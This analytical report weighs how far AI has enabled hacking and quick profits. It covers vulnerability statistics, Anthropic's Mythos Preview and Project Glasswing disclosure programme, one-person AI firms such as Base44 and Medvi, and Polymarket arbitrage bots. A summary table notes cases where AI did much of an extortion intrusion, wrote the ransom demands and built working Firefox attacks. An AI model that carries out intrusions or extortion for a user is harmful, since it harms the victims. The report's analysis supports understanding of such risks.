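A single flaw can work against thousands of organisations, so attackers don't need most of the new ones. More than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already exploited one of them. Talos expects discoveries to peak once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. Discoveries of an older class of flaw, first recognised in 2000, peaked in 2005 and then declined.

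These figures don't yet include all exploitation of recent flaws, since attackers may exploit a flaw months after its publication and defenders may take even longer to notice. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but a large increase in new flaws also lowers the median age of those available to exploit. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

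These counts are of little use for tracking small groups. A flaw is counted once whether one intelligence service used it against a single embassy or 500 amateurs used it against 20,000 shops. The 10% rise in exploited flaws is therefore compatible with a large increase in the number of small groups attacking people, or with no increase.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to make cyberattacks much easier, so it did not put the model on general sale. On 7 April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as giving defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. The project was a deliberate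 attempt to use what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

When the buffer ended depends on which later model counts. Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. But it added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so a small group could not rent the full hacking ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai published that model's parameters on 25 August, 140 days after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues wrote a month later that comparable models had arrived.

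That may be slightly early. Epoch AI's cyber index rates GLM-5.3 level with closed models released six to seven months earlier, which would predate Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting a free rival as dangerous. Still, the Firefox test shows that GLM-5.3 can do the kind of work that worried Anthropic, even if less well.

Researchers customarily give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If the buffer ended on day 140, only flaws reported in the first 50 days had the full 90 days for a repair before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it, because someone has to confirm the report, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. For many open-source programs, that person is an unpaid volunteer.

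Recorded fixes lag far behind findings in Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. By 2 November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes from these figures that the project burdens developers without making software much safer. It cites curl, a widely used data-transfer program, whose developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. VulnCheck could link only 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them.

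EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told developers about 5,087 of its findings. The 217 fixes amount to 4.3% of those, which is a fairer repair rate than 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, because developers had not yet been told about the rest. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them, so the low repair rate doesn't mean that most reports were wrong. By the end of November, developers had patched 629 of the 5,087, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two counts are four weeks apart, and some of the difference may come from fixes being recorded late.

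The project's public record is also incomplete because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws have been verified through Glasswing, presumably including those the partners repaired quietly. Mozilla is the clearest success. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, before releasing the version concerned, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

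The buffer helped organisations that had early access and enough staff, but did much less for volunteers who received a list of problems. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. A shorter period gives attackers less time to find the same flaw independently, but also gives overworked volunteers less time to fix it. Every public fix also opens a new patch gap, so finding more flaws gives attackers more fixes to study unless the fixes reach users faster.

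### Companies with very few employees

Lawful businesses leave better financial records than criminals do. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44 alone in early 2025. Its users describe an app in ordinary language and AI builds it. Shlomo also used AI heavily to write the product. In June, when Base44 was about six months old and had eight employees, the website builder Wix bought it for about $80 million, with further payments depending on its results. The price is reliable because Wix is a listed company. The figures for Base44's earlier profits, including $189,000 in May, come from Shlomo.

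AI was essential to Base44, both as the product and as a substitute for a larger team. Base44 gained from being ahead of bigger software companies that had not yet built the same thing, not from slow regulation. Shlomo's chance to profit from that lead ended when one of those companies bought the business. The proceeds are a retained advantage, since no fine or refund is likely to reduce them.

The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, had sales of $401 million in 2025 and a profit of roughly $65 million, or about 16% of sales. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had one employee, his brother. Gallagher used AI to write the website's code, produce advertisements and answer customers.

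Medvi paid other companies to provide the doctors, fill the prescriptions and ship the drugs, so two people did only part of the work behind those sales. Hims & Hers, a larger rival, had sales of about $2.4 billion and more than 2,400 employees. That is about $1 million per employee, compared with $200 million per employee at Medvi. Most of that difference probably comes from outsourcing, which companies could do long before chatbots.

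The legal opening came mainly from drug-shortage rules rather than AI. American pharmacies may copy a patented drug while it is in short supply, which allowed sellers like Medvi to offer cheap weight-loss drugs. The Food and Drug Administration had declared the main shortages over by February 2025, but many sellers carried on with versions they presented as tailored to the patient. In February 2026 the agency warned Medvi about misleading claims on its website. Gallagher seems to have used AI to take advantage of a gap in drug regulation quickly, and fines or lawsuits could still reduce what he keeps.

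### Automated traders on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy shares in the outcome of an event. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each together always pay $1. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49, a trader who buys both makes 3 cents whatever happens. These opportunities disappear quickly, so a program that checks thousands of prices a minute has a large advantage over a person.

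*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looked for such trades on Polymarket, the best-known of these markets, where a public blockchain records every purchase. It estimated that traders made about $40 million from them in the year to April 2025. The most successful account made about $2 million in roughly 4,000 trades, an average of about $500 each.

These trading profits are easy to verify, but it is hard to tell whether AI produced them. A program doesn't need AI to add two prices, and trading firms have used similar programs for decades. A language model can write such a program for someone who can't, and it can spot related questions whose prices contradict each other, but the blockchain does not record who or what chose a trade. It also doesn't record whether an account belongs to one student or to a professional firm with 50 staff.

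Polymarket ended part of this opportunity without a regulator having to act. Some traders had been watching cryptocurrency prices elsewhere and buying shares in its 15-minute price contracts before the odds adjusted. In January 2026, Polymarket introduced fees of up to about 3% on those contracts. On the purchase above, a 3% fee takes 2.9 of the 3 cents. Traders who had already withdrawn their profits kept them.

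The table sets the cases side by side. AI clearly did most of the skilled work in only some of them.

| Case | People | Time | Result | What AI contributed | What ended the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox test | 6 researchers | Up to 48 hours per version, plus preparation | Working attacks on 6 versions | Nearly all the technical work | Mozilla fixed a flaw the attacks relied on |
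| Extortion with Claude | Apparently 1 | About a month | At least 17 victims; payments unknown | Much of the intrusion and the ransom demands | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Firewall break-ins | 1 or a few | 38 days | Over 600 devices | Planning and software | No known end; better passwords stop it |
| Phone accounts in Japan | 3 | Some months | About $50,000 | Improvements to a program | Arrest |
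| Base44 | 1, later 8 | 6 months | $80 million sale | The product and much of its code | Sale to a larger company |
| Medvi | 2, plus contractors | 1 year | $401 million in sales | Code, advertising, customer service | Still open, with an official warning |
| Top Polymarket account | Unknown | 1 year | About $2 million | Unknown | Competition, and fees on some contracts |

### What incident reports leave out

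The most successful criminals may be missing from this table. A company that pays a ransom has little reason to publicise it, and the police can't count a theft that nobody has noticed. Most detailed reports also come from the developers of closed models, who can't see how people use open-weight ones.

Reports of misuse could therefore fall while misuse rises. Suppose 100 criminal groups use AI one year, 60 of them through closed models, and developers catch and describe half of those 60. The public learns of 30 groups. If 200 groups use AI the next year, but only 40 use closed models and developers again catch and describe half of those, the public learns of 20.

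Failures are missing too, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Ament and colleagues published their failure against Chrome, but a gang that spends $100,000 and fails won't, and neither will the thousands of people who asked a chatbot to help them start a company and never found a customer. Nobody can calculate the odds from Shlomo's success without knowing how many others tried. The crypto studies had lists of projects that raised nothing, but no such list exists for one-person AI businesses.

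Most of the sources here also stand to gain from their findings. Anthropic sells the models it describes as powerful and the safeguards it describes as effective. VulnCheck sells data about exploited flaws, so it benefits when customers think a raw count of flaws is a poor guide. Talos recommends Cisco products in the same post as its figures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and announced that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

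Sources with a stake in their claims can still be accurate, and some of these claims can be checked. Mozilla confirmed the second Firefox flaw by fixing it, and Wix's shareholders would have noticed if the $80 million had been invented. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the count of 17 extortion victims in the same way, because the company did not name them.
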